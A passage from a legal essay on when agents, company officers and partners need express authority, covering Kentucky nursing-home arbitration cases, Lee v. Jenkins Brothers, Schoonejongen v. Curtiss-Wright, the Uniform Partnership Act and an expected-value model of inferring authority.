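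*Norris*, decided on 14 August 2025, involved no power of attorney. Sandra Norris wanted to place her husband, Rayford, who had Alzheimer's disease, in a care facility in Lexington. The facility required a four-page arbitration agreement, which she signed. A Tennessee court had made her his conservator, but nobody had registered the order in Kentucky, and it had no effect there at the time. After her husband's death she sued, alleging that he had suffered falls, weight loss and an infected bedsore in the facility's care.

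The facility relied on a Kentucky statute that lets a spouse make health-care decisions for an incapacitated patient who has left no instructions. The statute defines a health-care decision as giving or withdrawing consent to a "medical procedure, treatment, or intervention". The court unanimously held that signing an arbitration agreement is not a health-care decision, even when a facility insists on it. Chief Justice Lambert saw no conflict with *Clark*, because the rule that an agent needs authority applies to every contract.

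| Resident | Source of the relative's authority | Arbitration agreement | Did the relative have authority to sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alma Duncan | Power of attorney for "requisite and necessary" acts | Optional | No |
| Van Buren Adams | Power to sign contracts and bring lawsuits | Optional | No |
| Joe Wellner | Power to make contracts about property and sue for debts | Optional | No |
| Olive Clark | Power over "all matters", "in any possible way" | Optional | Yes, after the federal decision |
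| Tommy Patton | Powers "necessary or desirable" for support and health | Required for admission | Yes |
| Christine Jackson | Guardianship | Optional | No |
| Rayford Norris | Statute on medical decisions by a spouse | Required for admission | No |

Most of these results depended on whether the home required the agreement, with residents generally bound only if it did. Mrs Clark was the only person bound by an optional agreement, even though her document was the least specific. The Kentucky majority had read her unusually wide grant literally, and then could no longer use the rule it had relied on to limit that grant. Norris was not bound by a required agreement because he had not appointed anyone, and the statute that gave his wife authority limited it to medical treatment.

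*Norris* protects patients who never chose an agent, but it could make them harder to place in a nursing home. A facility that insists on arbitration now has a reason to turn away a patient whose wife has no power of attorney or guardianship, since her signature will not bind him.

Even an agent with authority to accept arbitration cannot give up every claim arising from a resident's death. Under Kentucky law, a wrongful-death claim belongs to the surviving relatives, not the resident's estate. *Ping* established that a resident cannot sign it away, either personally or through an agent, and Abramson still accepted that rule in her *Whisman* dissent. Justia's *Richmond Health Facilities v. Nichols* (2016) summarises a federal appeal in which the resident had signed the agreement himself, and the Sixth Circuit held that federal arbitration law did not displace Kentucky's rule. The U.S. District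 Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky's *GGNSC Frankfort, LLC et al v. Moore* (2017) likewise left a wrongful-death claim in state court while sending the estate's other claims to arbitration. An express grant would not have changed this, because principals cannot delegate power over other people's claims.

### A routine term or an unforeseen waiver

None of these relatives gained anything by signing. As close family, they probably stood to share in whatever the estate recovered, so they had reason to keep the right to sue. A conflict of interest therefore cannot explain why a court would refuse to infer their authority. The agreements also did not give away property or change who would inherit it.

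The waiver is hard to undo after the first thirty days. Donna Ping could have cancelled within that period, as could residents under the Extendicare and Kindred agreements, whereas a gift usually carries no such right. But a right to cancel is of little use to a daughter who does not know what she has signed, or to a mother recovering from a stroke. Once the period ends, the resident is bound for the rest of the stay, and the family may not notice the agreement until something has gone wrong.

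Lack of foresight is the best reason for caution, but it is a stronger reason in some of the cases than in others. Mrs Duncan signed her power of attorney eight years before she entered the home. Adams signed his just weeks before, when a nursing home was presumably easier to foresee. The *Whisman* majority conceded that arbitration clauses are common in nursing-home contracts and that a principal might expect to need a home one day, but held that this made no difference. It should make some difference under comment h, because the test is what the principal would likely have anticipated.

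The dissenters' objection that arbitration is a routine term is therefore serious. But the people who sign a form may not know about a term that is routine for the companies that write it. Donna Ping did not realise she was agreeing to arbitration even with the form in front of her. She is only one person, and neither side in *Whisman* cited evidence of what most principals know or expect.

People also disagree about whether the waiver does any harm. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Kindred Nursing Centers Limited Partnership v. Clark* summarises the group's argument that arbitration is fair, efficient and inexpensive, and benefits individuals as well as companies. The Chamber represents businesses that prefer arbitration, but if it is right, residents lose little by giving up a jury trial. The opinions cannot settle the point because they contain no figures comparing what residents recover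 from arbitrators and from juries.

When the arbitration agreement is optional, a court can refuse to infer that an agent had authority to sign it, even without knowing whether arbitration is better for the resident. The resident gets the same bed and care either way. If arbitration is quicker and cheaper, the family can still agree to it after a dispute arises, when they know what the claim is about. The home loses the certainty that every dispute will be arbitrated, but it wrote the form and can ask to see a document that allows the agent to sign it.

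Hughes reported in 2017 that many Kentucky lawyers had begun asking clients whether their agents should be able to agree to arbitration, and writing the answer into the power of attorney. She welcomed this and expected later documents to be clearer. This practice does not help people who signed older documents and have since lost the capacity to change them.

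## Company officers and partners: acts outside ordinary business

Businesses depend on general grants of authority, though seldom on powers of attorney. A board appoints a president to run a company, and two people who open a shop as partners can each act for the firm, usually without anyone listing what they may do. This general authority covers acts in the ordinary course of the business. An extraordinary act, meaning one outside that course, needs specific approval from the board, the shareholders or the other partners.

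*Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency*, a textbook chapter, lists a manager's ordinary powers as buying goods, hiring and firing staff, selling stock, taking in receipts and paying debts. Without express permission, a manager may not sell part of the business or start a new one. Similarly, under section 7 of the United Kingdom's *Partnership Act 1890*, a partner who pledges the firm's credit for a purpose apparently unconnected with its ordinary business does not bind the firm unless the other partners specially authorised the pledge. Although the section's heading refers to "private purposes", the test is the connection with the business, so the rule also covers a partner who pledges the firm's credit to help a stranger.

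Unlike the list in NCCUSL's power-of-attorney statute, "extraordinary" is a description, and somebody has to decide which acts fit it.

### A pension for a recruit: Lee v. Jenkins Brothers (1959)

In 1920 Bernard Lee was thirty and earned $4,000 a year as business manager of the Crane Company's plant in Bridgeport, Connecticut. Crane had agreed to sell the plant to Jenkins Brothers, a customer that by Lee's account had never run a factory. Jenkins wanted to keep Crane's experienced staff, but Lee hesitated to move because he had thirteen years' service towards a Crane pension.

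Lee later testified that Farnham Yardley, the president of Jenkins, met him in a hotel suite and promised him a pension of up to $1,500 a year from the age of sixty, "regardless of what happened". Yardley also chaired the board, owned a substantial number of shares and had married into the Jenkins family. Nobody wrote the promise down. Lee became a vice-president and director, but the company dismissed him in 1945, when he was 55. He sued for the pension ten years later, and by the time of the trial everyone else who had been in the suite had died.

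Lee lost in *Lee v. Jenkins Brothers* (1959). Judge Medina wrote for the Second Circuit that no reasonable jury could find that Yardley had promised more than credit for Lee's years at Crane, and the Jenkins pension plan had already given Lee that credit. Because the case might go to the Supreme Court, Medina also considered whether the larger promise, if Yardley had made it, would have bound the company.

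Lee had no evidence that Jenkins had actually authorised the promise. He had not produced the company's by-laws or shown how it usually dealt with Yardley. Lee therefore had to rely on apparent authority, which depended on whether he could reasonably have believed that a man in Yardley's position could promise him the pension.

Jenkins relied on the usual rule that a president can bind a company in the regular course of business but cannot make an "extraordinary" contract for it. Medina complained that courts often called a contract extraordinary without giving a reason. The decisions he collected also conflict. In 1949 a California court found authority for the sale of a company's only property, but in 1897 a Connecticut court had refused to find it for a comparable sale. An officer could guarantee another company's debt in an Idaho case but not in an Iowa one. Several courts refused to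 let officers give company property away, yet one upheld a substantial pledge to a hospital.

Medina found a clearer pattern in employment contracts. A president can hire people for a reasonable number of years and set their pay. But most courts refused to let any executive promise a job for life to an employee who gave nothing in return except work. Courts that gave reasons objected that such a contract restricts shareholders and future boards, exposes the company to disproportionate liability, and runs for a long and indefinite time.

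Only the last objection applied to Lee's pension. Jenkins could still dismiss him, and it did. Jenkins's liability could not exceed $1,500 a year, however high his salary rose. Medina pointed out that Yardley could clearly have offered Lee a starting salary of $10,000. The extra $6,000 a year would have come to $150,000 over Lee's 25 years at Jenkins. A pension paid until he was eighty would have cost $30,000, with nothing due until 1950. Pensions were also a common benefit, and Jenkins badly needed managers.

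Medina therefore thought that a jury could reasonably have found apparent authority. But Lee believed that a single week's work would have earned him the pension, and Medina knew of no American jurisdiction in which Yardley's apparent authority would have covered such a promise, if Yardley had actually made it.

In Medina's view, a contract is extraordinary if it is so important to the company that an outsider would naturally suppose that only the board or the shareholders could make it. For other contracts, apparent authority is a question of fact that depends on such things as the amount, the company's size and usual way of doing business, the officer's position and the reason for the contract.

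He preferred this narrow meaning of "extraordinary" because companies had changed since courts developed the rule in the late nineteenth century. Officers often ran a business with little supervision from the board, and outsiders relied on them. Business moved too quickly for directors to approve everything even slightly unusual. A strict rule also let a company benefit from its president's contracts and then disown them when they became inconvenient. An elderly man who gives his daughter a power of attorney is much less likely to exploit the rule in this way.

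Judge Hand disagreed with his colleagues on both questions. He thought a jury should have decided whether to believe Lee, but that a president had no authority to make a contract lasting for the other party's life. Courts in six states, including New York and New Jersey, had settled the point. Hand's rule is easier to apply, since anyone can see whether a contract lasts for life. But Medina's is better reasoned, because a board has little reason to worry about a long contract that costs little and lets the company dismiss the employee. Still, Medina's view has limited weight as precedent, because Lee had already lost on the facts and the court was only predicting what Connecticut's judges would decide.

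### Ending retirees' health cover: Schoonejongen v. Curtiss-Wright (1998)

Lee wanted to hold a company to its president's promise, while the retired employees of the Curtiss-Wright Corporation wanted to undo a decision because the company's officers had made it without the board.

Curtiss-Wright had provided health insurance to people who retired from its plant in Wood-Ridge, New Jersey, since 1966. In 1983 it issued a new plan description under which retirees would lose their cover if their plant closed. The plant closed later that year, and the company stopped the insurance. The retirees sued in 1984 and six years later won more than $2 million. On the company's first appeal, the Third Circuit upheld the award in *Schoonejongen v. Curtiss-Wright Corporation* (1994).

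Curtiss-Wright's employee benefit plan allowed "the Company" to amend it. Federal law required the plan to identify who could make changes, and the appeal judges thought this wording did not. In 1995 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because ordinary company law determines who can act for a company. It sent the case back for a decision on who at Curtiss-Wright had authority to amend the plan and whether that person had approved the new term.

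The board had not approved ending the retirees' medical cover. According to the company, Charles Ehinger, an executive vice-president, had approved it after Roland Berner, the president and chief executive, orally put him in charge of employee benefits. The retirees replied that ending the cover was an extraordinary act that needed the board's explicit approval.

Judge Seitz rejected this argument in the Third Circuit's *Schoonejongen v. Curtiss-Wright Corp* (1998). The by-laws gave Berner "general and active control" of the business and power to fix employees' pay, and Seitz regarded retirees' health cover as a type of pay. The directors had also not objected when Ehinger set up the plan in 1976 without asking them. If they thought he could create the plan on his own, they would hardly have regarded an amendment as extraordinary. Seitz found that Berner had validly passed his authority to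 Ehinger, even though the amendment required judgment and nobody had recorded the delegation in writing. He reasoned that senior officers of a large company have to leave some discretionary decisions to others.

The board's silence helped the company because Curtiss-Wright's directors knew that Ehinger was running the plan and could have stopped him. Howard Bankerd's silence did not help his lawyer, because Bankerd did not know what the lawyer was planning. Even so, Seitz's inference was generous to the company, since directors who are content to let an officer create a benefit may not have considered who could end it. The board did not try to approve the amendment until November 1990, and the court had already refused to count that approval because it would have defeated rights the retirees had acquired in the meantime.

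The retirees' argument has some appeal because losing health insurance is serious for an elderly person. But the rule protects the principal, which was the company, Curtiss-Wright. The amendment reduced its costs, and it could have restored the cover later. The retirees needed a contractual right to lifetime insurance, which the courts had found they did not have.

### Size, risk, duration and cost of reversal

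Seitz could rely on by-laws and past practice. When neither settles the question, the reasons courts gave for refusing to enforce lifetime contracts suggest weighing the act's size relative to the company, its risk, how long its effects last, and how hard it would be to reverse.

Suppose a furniture company has $20 million in assets and earns $2 million a year in profit. Its president signs two contracts. The first is a three-year warehouse lease at $150,000 a year, which the company can end on six months' notice. In the second, the company guarantees a ten-year bank loan of $12 million to its main timber supplier for a fee of $100,000.

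| | Warehouse lease | Loan guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $450,000 in rent, about 2 per cent of assets | Up to $12 million, which is 60 per cent of assets and six years' profit |
| Risk | The company may not need the space | The company must pay if the supplier cannot |
| Duration | Three years | Ten years |
| Cost of reversal | Six months' rent, or $75,000 | Whatever the bank demands for a release, possibly the whole debt |

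The lease costs the company money from the start, while the guarantee brings in a fee, so a test based on immediate spending would rank them in the wrong order. The president can sign the lease on her general authority, but she should take the guarantee to the board because it stakes more than half the company on another firm's ability to pay its debts. Waiting a few weeks for approval matters little with a ten-year loan, though it would matter a great deal if she had to ask before every order of timber.

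The cost of reversal is a sum of money, and it can be small even when nobody can undo the act itself. If the company saws $5,000 worth of oak to the wrong length, it can't put the planks back together, but it can buy more oak for $5,000. If it sells its best workshop for $3 million and the buyer will sell it back only for $5 million, reversing the sale costs $2 million. Selling the workshop is therefore the act that needs the board's approval, even though spoiling the oak is more permanent.

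Lee's pension shows why a court has to consider this factor together with the others. Once Lee had worked for a reasonable time, Jenkins could not have withdrawn the promise without his agreement, but keeping it would have cost at most $1,500 a year. A promise of lifetime employment would have been no easier to withdraw, and it would have committed the company to a full salary, which in Lee's case reached $25,000.

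The factors also help explain an exception that Hand found hard to justify rationally. Courts had generally enforced a promise of lifetime employment when an injured worker accepted it to settle a claim against the company. Such a contract lasts as long as any other lifetime job, but it rids the company of a lawsuit that might have cost more, so the new risk replaces one the company already had.

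### The five acts in the Uniform Partnership Act of 1914

Partnership law once used a list. The conference that later drafted the model power-of-attorney statute approved the Uniform Partnership Act in 1914. According to Weidner's *The Revised Uniform Partnership Act Midstream*, every state except Louisiana eventually enacted it, and the conference left it unchanged for more than 75 years.

Section 9 makes each partner an agent of the firm for carrying on its business in the usual way. Section 9(3) then withholds five acts from a partner unless the other partners have authorised them or have abandoned the business. If three partners own a printing shop, one of them acting alone may not:

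- Assign the firm's property in trust for its creditors, or to someone who promises to pay its debts. The presses and paper would pass to the trustee or the new owner, leaving the partners with nothing to print on.
- Dispose of the firm's goodwill, meaning the value of its name and its regular customers. The partners would keep the presses but lose much of the trade that made them worth having.
- Do anything else that would make it impossible to carry on the ordinary business, such as selling the only press.
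- Confess a judgment in a creditor's favour. The others would lose the chance to dispute the debt, and because partners are personally liable for what the firm owes, the creditor might be able to pursue their own savings.
- Submit a claim or liability of the firm to arbitration, or to a "reference", in which a referee hears the dispute. The firm might still win, but it would give up an ordinary trial.

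Under this section, a partner lacks authority to sell the goodwill even at an excellent price and with the money divided fairly. The section applies whether or not the partner gains personally. It restricts acts because of their effect on the firm, which varies a good deal within the list. Selling the only press stops the business, while agreeing to arbitrate a dispute over an unpaid bill lets the shop keep printing.

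### Why the 1997 revision dropped the list

In January 1986 an American Bar Association subcommittee recommended extensive changes to the Act, according to the official comments in the Maine Legislature's *LD 1609*. The revised Act of 1997 has no equivalent of section 9(3). Under its section 301, a partner can bind the firm by acts that appear to be in the ordinary course of its business or business of the same kind. Any other act binds the firm only if the other partners authorised it.

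The official comment on section 301 explains that the omission leaves courts to decide the outer limits of a partner's authority. The drafters expected most of the listed acts, including disposing of goodwill, to remain outside those limits. They wanted more flexibility for the others and singled out the rule that submitting a firm's claim to arbitration always requires every partner's consent, which they considered "archaic".

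This doesn't mean that one partner alone may agree to arbitrate any dispute. If a paper merchant sends the printing shop a bad batch worth $3,000, a partner who agrees to let an arbitrator settle the price is dealing with an everyday problem. If the shop has a $2 million claim against the maker of a defective press, and will close unless it wins, the decision to arbitrate may still need the consent of all three partners.

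When the conference approved the original list in 1914, Congress had not yet passed the Federal Arbitration Act, and American courts were often unwilling to enforce agreements to arbitrate. A partner then could reasonably have been surprised to learn that another partner had submitted the firm's claim to arbitration. By the 1990s, arbitration clauses were so common in commercial contracts that requiring a partner to consult the others about each one would have made even routine purchases of supplies difficult.

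Arbitration still meant giving up a judge and jury, but business people had come to expect it. An act can thus become ordinary while its legal effect stays the same. The argument that a principal probably did not foresee an act no longer holds once principals regularly expect their agents to do it. Medina treated pensions in a similar way. One of the few earlier decisions on a president's authority to grant them concerned a promise made in 1886, and he thought a case from that period was of little help in 1959.

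Different principals also have different expectations at any given time. A clause that a printer sees every week may be unfamiliar to an elderly patient, as in the Kentucky nursing-home cases.

Practice within a single company can also make an act ordinary, as it did at Curtiss-Wright, but only if the principal knows about the practice. Otherwise officers could expand their authority by repeatedly exceeding it in secret. If the furniture company's president had signed five large guarantees without the directors' knowledge, they would have had no reason to expect another.

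A statutory list cannot follow these changes until a legislature amends it. Wisconsin's partnership statute was still based on the 1914 Act when lawyers there reviewed a bill to bring it into line with the revision (State Bar of Wisconsin, *Wisconsin Revised Uniform Partnership Act*). On the other hand, a bank that read the 1914 list knew that one partner could not confess a judgment, whereas under section 301 it has to predict what a court will consider ordinary. This uncertainty is tolerable in business because the bank can usually ask the other partners. It is harder to accept when the principal has dementia and nobody can ask him. That is a good reason for NCCUSL to have kept a list for powers of attorney nine years after dropping the one for partnerships.

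### Acts that end the business itself

Partners' lack of foresight cannot explain why the drafters expected the sale of goodwill to stay outside a partner's authority. People often sell businesses, and some founders plan to sell from the day they open.

The better explanation is that partners have authority to run the business on the assumption that it will continue. A partner who orders too much paper for the printing shop is still managing it, though badly, but selling its name and customers goes beyond management and is a decision for all three owners.

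Company law reserves comparable decisions to the shareholders. *Functions And Powers Of Directors* describes statutes that require their approval, not just the board's, for mergers, voluntary dissolution, the sale or lease of all or substantially all the company's assets, and changes to its charter, the document that establishes it. A merger can leave someone who chose to invest in a furniture company owning part of a shipping line instead. The choice of what to invest in belongs to the shareholders, even though the directors may have foreseen the merger for years and may understand it much better.

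These acts also tend to be very hard to reverse. Once a firm has closed, its staff find other jobs and its customers find other suppliers, and buying back the premises will not bring them back. This makes the owners' consent more important, but the decision would still be theirs even if a buyer offered to return the business on request.

The exception in section 9(3) for partners who have abandoned the business fits this explanation. If two of the three printers have left for good, the third needs a way to pay the creditors and close the shop, and the other two have already given up the business that requiring their consent would have protected.

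The amount of property sold is a less reliable guide to whether a sale is ordinary business. A company formed to build and sell one block of flats is carrying out its ordinary business when its president sells the block, even if the block is all it owns. But a president who sells a hotel company's only hotel is acting outside its ordinary business, even at an excellent price, because the sale leaves the company with money and no business.

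## Which reasons explain the rules

The president of a company that owns one hotel needs the owners' consent to sell it, even at an excellent price. Arthur King, however, lacked authority because he got no price. One reason may not explain both results. The table compares the main cases and gives their outcomes in the last column.

| Case and act | Agent gained? | Gave property away or changed who inherits? | Hard to undo? | Principal unlikely to have foreseen it? | Was general authority enough? |
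|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *King v. Bankerd*: lawyer gives a client's share of a house to the client's wife | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Casey*: son gives away his mother's cash and land | Yes | Yes | Yes | Judges disagreed | No |
| *Pruitt*: daughter continues her mother's gifts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Ferrara*: nephew takes his uncle's estate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Not at issue; the grant was express, but he still lost |
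| Archdiocese of St Louis: agents try to replace a charity as beneficiary | Yes | Yes | After the principal's death | Doubtful | No |
| *Ping*: daughter signs an optional arbitration agreement | No | No | After 30 days | Yes | No |
| *Whisman* (Van Buren Adams): the same | No | No | After 30 days | Less clearly | No |
| *Clark* (Olive Clark): the same | No | No | After 30 days | Probably | Yes, after the federal decision |
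| *Lee v. Jenkins Brothers*: president promises a pension | No | No | Yes, but at little cost | No | Possibly |
| *Schoonejongen*: officer ends retirees' health cover | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Some of these entries are matters of judgement, and people litigate unusual cases, so counting the rows proves little. But a single case can show that a reason is not the whole explanation if the court required express words when the reason was absent, or accepted general words when it was present.

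Self-benefit does not explain the rules. Courts refused to infer authority for King and Donna Ping, who gained nothing, but inferred it for Suzanne Pruitt's daughter, who shared in the gifts.

The danger of dishonest agents doesn't seem to explain why the law requires express words for gifts to other people. A legislature might answer that it has to write one rule for honest and dishonest agents, and that gifts are the easiest way for a dishonest agent to get rich, but a rule against gifts to the agent would deal with that danger. NCCUSL wrote such a rule in section 201(b) of its model statute and still required express words for gifts to anybody else.

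### Permanent acts that need no express words

Suppose the father with $800,000 has given his daughter only a general grant under the model statute. Section 204 lets her sell his house, and if the buyer won't sell it back, the father loses it for good. Section 203 lets her settle his lawsuit, which will normally end his claim even if his injuries turn out to be worse than anyone thought. If he owns a business, section 209 lets her liquidate it. But she may not change the beneficiary of his life insurance from his sister to his brother, even though she could reverse the change the next morning by sending the insurer another form.

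The rules on life insurance are especially hard to explain by permanence. Under section 210, the daughter can use her general authority to surrender her father's policy for its cash value. His sister then gets nothing from it, and he may be too old or ill to buy another. So the daughter needs an express grant to name a new beneficiary but not to end the policy.

Some agents have less freedom to settle claims. A Pennsylvania lawyer, for example, needs the client's express authority, according to *Agency Law and Contract Formation* (Rasmusen 2003), an economist's study of when contracts made by agents should bind their principals. A settlement is just as final under either rule, so permanence cannot explain the difference. A likelier reason is that a lawyer can usually consult the client, while NCCUSL had to provide for principals who can no longer be consulted.

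### What the principal gets in return

When the daughter sells the house, her father gets the sale price. A settlement brings him money or frees him from a claim, and surrendering the policy brings him its cash value. A gift, a disclaimer or a change of beneficiary brings him nothing. This lack of a return explains most of the list in section 201(a), and does so better than permanence.

A payment also gives a court something to measure. If the daughter sells the house for $380,000, a judge can compare that with what similar houses were selling for. Leaving money to a brother instead of a sister has no market price, so the judge can only ask what the father wanted, and he may no longer be able to say. Undoing the act is also easier to justify when nobody has paid for it. A buyer who loses the house loses what he paid for, while someone who must return a gift is usually no worse off than before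 he received it.

The Kentucky cases fit this explanation better than one might expect. An agent who signed an arbitration agreement that the nursing home required for admission got her relative a place there, while an agent who signed an optional one got almost nothing in return except the home's own promise to arbitrate.

The model statute has some awkward exceptions, though. Under section 213, a general grant lets the daughter maintain the usual standard of living of anyone her father has customarily supported. She can pay for a granddaughter's university fees and usual holidays, and she can keep up his contributions to his church. He gets nothing in return, and the annual limit on gifts does not apply. But if he has never supported the granddaughter or shown any intention of doing so, even a $5,000 present to her needs an express grant.

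Section 211 lets the daughter move her father's property into a revocable trust that he created, even though this changes who inherits if the trust and the will name different people. In both sections, the father has already chosen who will benefit. The Maryland judges would not let King make that choice for Bankerd. It seems, then, that an agent needs express words to give away property when she would also have to choose who gets it.

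The one remaining exception is section 204, which allows an agent with a general grant to dedicate land to public use "with or without consideration", meaning with or without getting something in return. An owner may give up a strip of land for a road in return for permission to build on the rest, but the words also cover a plain donation. This may be a drafting accident because, according to NCCUSL's comments, most of the language in these sections came directly from its 1988 model form, which had no list of acts requiring express words.

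The missing return therefore explains rules about family property well, but not every express-grant rule. An agent who delegates her authority gives away none of her father's property, and a partner who sells the firm's goodwill may get a good price for it.

### Acts that come to light too late

A father whose daughter has sold his house will find out when he comes home to a stranger in the kitchen. But he may never learn that she has changed the beneficiary of his life insurance, because nobody has to tell him and the insurer pays out only after he dies. His sister, the original beneficiary, may not notice either, since she may never have known that he had named her. If only the daughter knows about the change, it is permanent in practice, even though she could reverse it in a morning.

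Late discovery helps explain why a beneficiary form is more dangerous than it looks, but it does not distinguish the listed acts from the others. Gifts are on the list, even though a deed giving away a house usually goes on a public register. The list omits ending an insurance policy, which the family may learn about only at the funeral. Late discovery matters mainly because it weakens the alternative to an express-grant rule, which is to let the agent act and sue her afterwards if she was disloyal.

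### Acts the principal never had in mind

Lack of foresight doesn't explain the rules on its own either. A retired teacher signs a document letting her son do everything she could do, because she wants him to pay the gas bill. Under sections 201(c) and 207, he can trade commodity futures, which are contracts to buy or sell goods such as wheat at a fixed price on a later date. She almost certainly never thought about this. His duty of care should keep him from gambling with her savings, but he doesn't need an express grant to trade.

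Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, uses foresight for a different purpose. She argues that someone who chooses to work through an agent should bear the foreseeable consequences of that choice, including losses from contracts the agent had no authority to make. Rasmusen's example of a grocer shows the difference between foreseeing an act and wanting it. The grocer's manager orders more fruit than the grocer wanted, and the grocer has to pay. The grocer could foresee that a manager would sometimes order too much, and in that sense he accepted some bad orders when he hired one, but he didn't want any of them. Dalley's principle is a good guide to who should pay an innocent supplier, but it doesn't determine what the manager may order.

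The comparison suggests why foresight matters more for some acts than for others. The grocer needs someone to order fruit every week, and profits from the good orders cover losses on the bad ones. Bankerd didn't regularly need someone to give away houses, so he had no similar gains to offset a loss.

### What naming the act achieves

Requiring the principal to name the act is a formality, and contract lawyers have long argued about what formalities are for. In English and American law, a promise usually binds only if the other party gives something in return, called consideration. Open Casebook's *Formalism in Our Law of Contracts*, a set of teaching materials, includes an 1839 Maine decision that a cent or a peppercorn would be enough. The consideration requirement therefore does little to ensure a fair exchange and needs some other justification.

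Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, gave the best-known answer in "Consideration and Form" (1941). He began with the traditional worries that witnesses may be mistaken or lie about promises to make gifts, and that people often make such promises on impulse. Both worries concern how a promise is made rather than its content, so a ceremony such as attaching a seal can remove them. Kennedy (2024), in *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy*, summarises Fuller's view that formalities provide evidence of what the parties agreed, make people think before committing themselves, and mark a clear line between promises the law will enforce and those it won't. Lawyers call these the evidentiary, cautionary and channelling functions.

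Fuller was writing about promises, but the evidentiary function applies easily to agents. Words the principal signed while competent are better evidence than a nephew's memory of a private conversation.

The cautionary function is harder to rely on, since initialling NCCUSL's list can become routine. Contract lawyers had the same problem with token consideration, which W. H. Page, who wrote a treatise on contracts, complained in 1920 was "a form as empty as the seal". New York lawyers came to see their state's gifts rider as a similarly empty form.

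The channelling function mostly benefits outsiders, such as bank clerks who have to decide whether to accept a document.

Fuller also asked whether the situation might already serve the formality's purpose. Suzanne Pruitt's yearly gifts and her talk with her lawyer had already served most of the purposes of an express clause. This is the best argument for statutes like Virginia's, which accept a history of giving in place of express words. It also helps explain why businesses can manage without a fixed list, since a company has by-laws and a record of what its directors have allowed before.

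A formality can do nothing about an act that is harmful in itself, as Dominick Ferrara's typed clause showed.

### Principals who don't know the rule

Kennedy points out that the main drawback of any formality is that a promise made without it is void, however clear the promisor's intention was. Olive Casey's family thought this had happened to her. If the father wants his daughter to make gifts but doesn't know he has to say so expressly, an express-grant rule defeats his wishes.

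One reply comes from the economics of contracts. A default is the rule that applies when people have said nothing on a point, and most defaults are guesses at what most people would have wanted. In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that lawmakers should sometimes choose a default that at least one party will dislike, because that party then has a reason to reveal what it wants or knows. American sales law, for example, fills in a reasonable price if a contract leaves the price out, but it does not fill in a quantity. The buyer and seller can easily state how much they are trading, and a court would find it hard to guess.

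An express-grant rule can work in the same way. A father who wants his agent to be able to make gifts has to say so, and a lawyer who knows the rule has a reason to ask him. Many Kentucky lawyers began asking clients about arbitration after the nursing-home cases. The rule also gives the nursing home a reason to ask what the agent may sign. It makes sense to put that pressure on the home because it handles the forms all the time, while the daughter may see only one in her life.

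But a default can't prompt people to reveal anything if they have never heard of it. A father who downloads a form without a list of powers will not learn that gifts need a separate line. In a 2002 reply to the legal scholar Eric Posner, Ayres acknowledged that the best rule in his and Gertner's model can depend on subtle differences in the parties' transaction costs. Those costs are close to zero for a client who is already in a lawyer's office and only has to add a line, but they are higher for someone filling in a form alone, who must first find out that the line is needed.

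Principals who don't know the default rule can be hurt whether it allows gifts or forbids them. If silence allowed gifts, a mother who did not want any could lose her savings because she did not know she had to forbid them. No default suits every principal who is unaware of it, so lawmakers have to ask which mistake does more harm. If the agent lacks a power the principal wanted her to have, the property usually stays where it is, and in a state such as Michigan the family can ask a judge for the authority. But the property may be gone if the agent had a power the principal did not want her to have.

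This reply is strongest for large gifts. With birthday presents, a mistake does little harm either way, and most parents probably want the presents to continue, so New York's exception for small customary gifts is sensible.

### When a guess is good enough

The comparison of mistakes can be put in numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the principal wanted the act, *B* the gain to him if he did, and *L* his loss if he did not. Inferring authority pays, on average, only if

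*pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*

Suppose the daughter is thinking of giving $60,000 of her father's money to his grandchildren this year. The gift saves $5,000 in tax if he would have wanted it, but he has lost $60,000 if he would not. She is 90 per cent sure that he would approve.

The expected gain is 0.9 × $5,000, or $4,500. The expected loss is 0.1 × $60,000, or $6,000. She should not make the gift, even though she is probably right about what he wants. She would have to be more than 92 per cent sure for the gift to be worth the risk.

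Now suppose she wants to move his savings to a bank that will pay him $500 more in interest. If he prefers the old bank, moving the money back will cost $50 in time and trouble. With the same 90 per cent confidence, the expected gain is $450 and the expected loss is $5. She would be right to move the money even if she thought there was only a 10 per cent chance he would approve.

These figures are invented, and nobody can measure *p* to the nearest percentage point. But they show how the four reasons work together. The agent has less evidence about an act that the principal is unlikely to have foreseen, so *p* is usually lower. An act that brings nothing in return, or that nobody can undo, has a higher *L*. A long history of giving raises *p*, and an unwanted gift does less harm to a principal as rich as Mrs Pruitt was.

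Self-benefit matters because the agent estimates *p*. If the $60,000 would go to the daughter's own children, she may persuade herself that she is 95 per cent sure. The expected gain then rises to $4,750 and the expected loss falls to $3,000, so the gift looks worthwhile. She can make this mistake honestly, by being a little too hopeful. Sympathy for somebody else, as in King's case, can have the same effect.

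### The cost of asking

If her father is well, the daughter can ask him instead of guessing. Suppose explaining the gift and getting a clear answer costs $200 in time and advice. She makes the gift only if he agrees, so the expected result of asking is $4,500 minus $200, or $4,300. Doing nothing is worth zero, and going ahead without asking loses $1,500 on average, so she should ask before making the gift.

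For the bank account, asking first would cost more than it saved, reducing the average value of moving the money from $445 to $250. In general, asking is better than guessing only when it costs less than (1 − *p*)*L*, the expected loss from a wrong guess. Rasmusen similarly notes that a seller dealing with an agent could always check the order with the principal, but if every seller did so, there would be little point in having an agent.

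People dealing with an agent sometimes have no time to check his authority. In 1863, during the American Civil War, a buyer's agent agreed to pay 40 cents a pound for 144 bales of cotton. His secret instructions were to pay 30 cents on average, and not to take ownership until the cotton reached Memphis. Ninety of the bales burned before anyone could load them onto a boat. In *Butler v. Maples* (1869), as Rasmusen recounts it, the US Supreme Court made the buyer pay for them, because the seller could not practically have delayed the sale to check.

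The difficulty of asking the owner also helps explain why a power of attorney can give wider authority than a company gives its president. The owners of the hotel company can meet and vote on a sale, but a hotel owner with dementia cannot approve one. If his agent had no power to sell, she might have to go to court whenever he needed money for his care.

Once the father has lost capacity, the daughter can't ask him about the gift. If applying to a court would cost $5,000, more than the $4,500 the gift is worth on average, the family will do nothing. In the nine cases out of ten in which he would have approved, he loses the tax saving. This loss is the real cost of an express-grant rule, and it falls on people who didn't know to include the grant.

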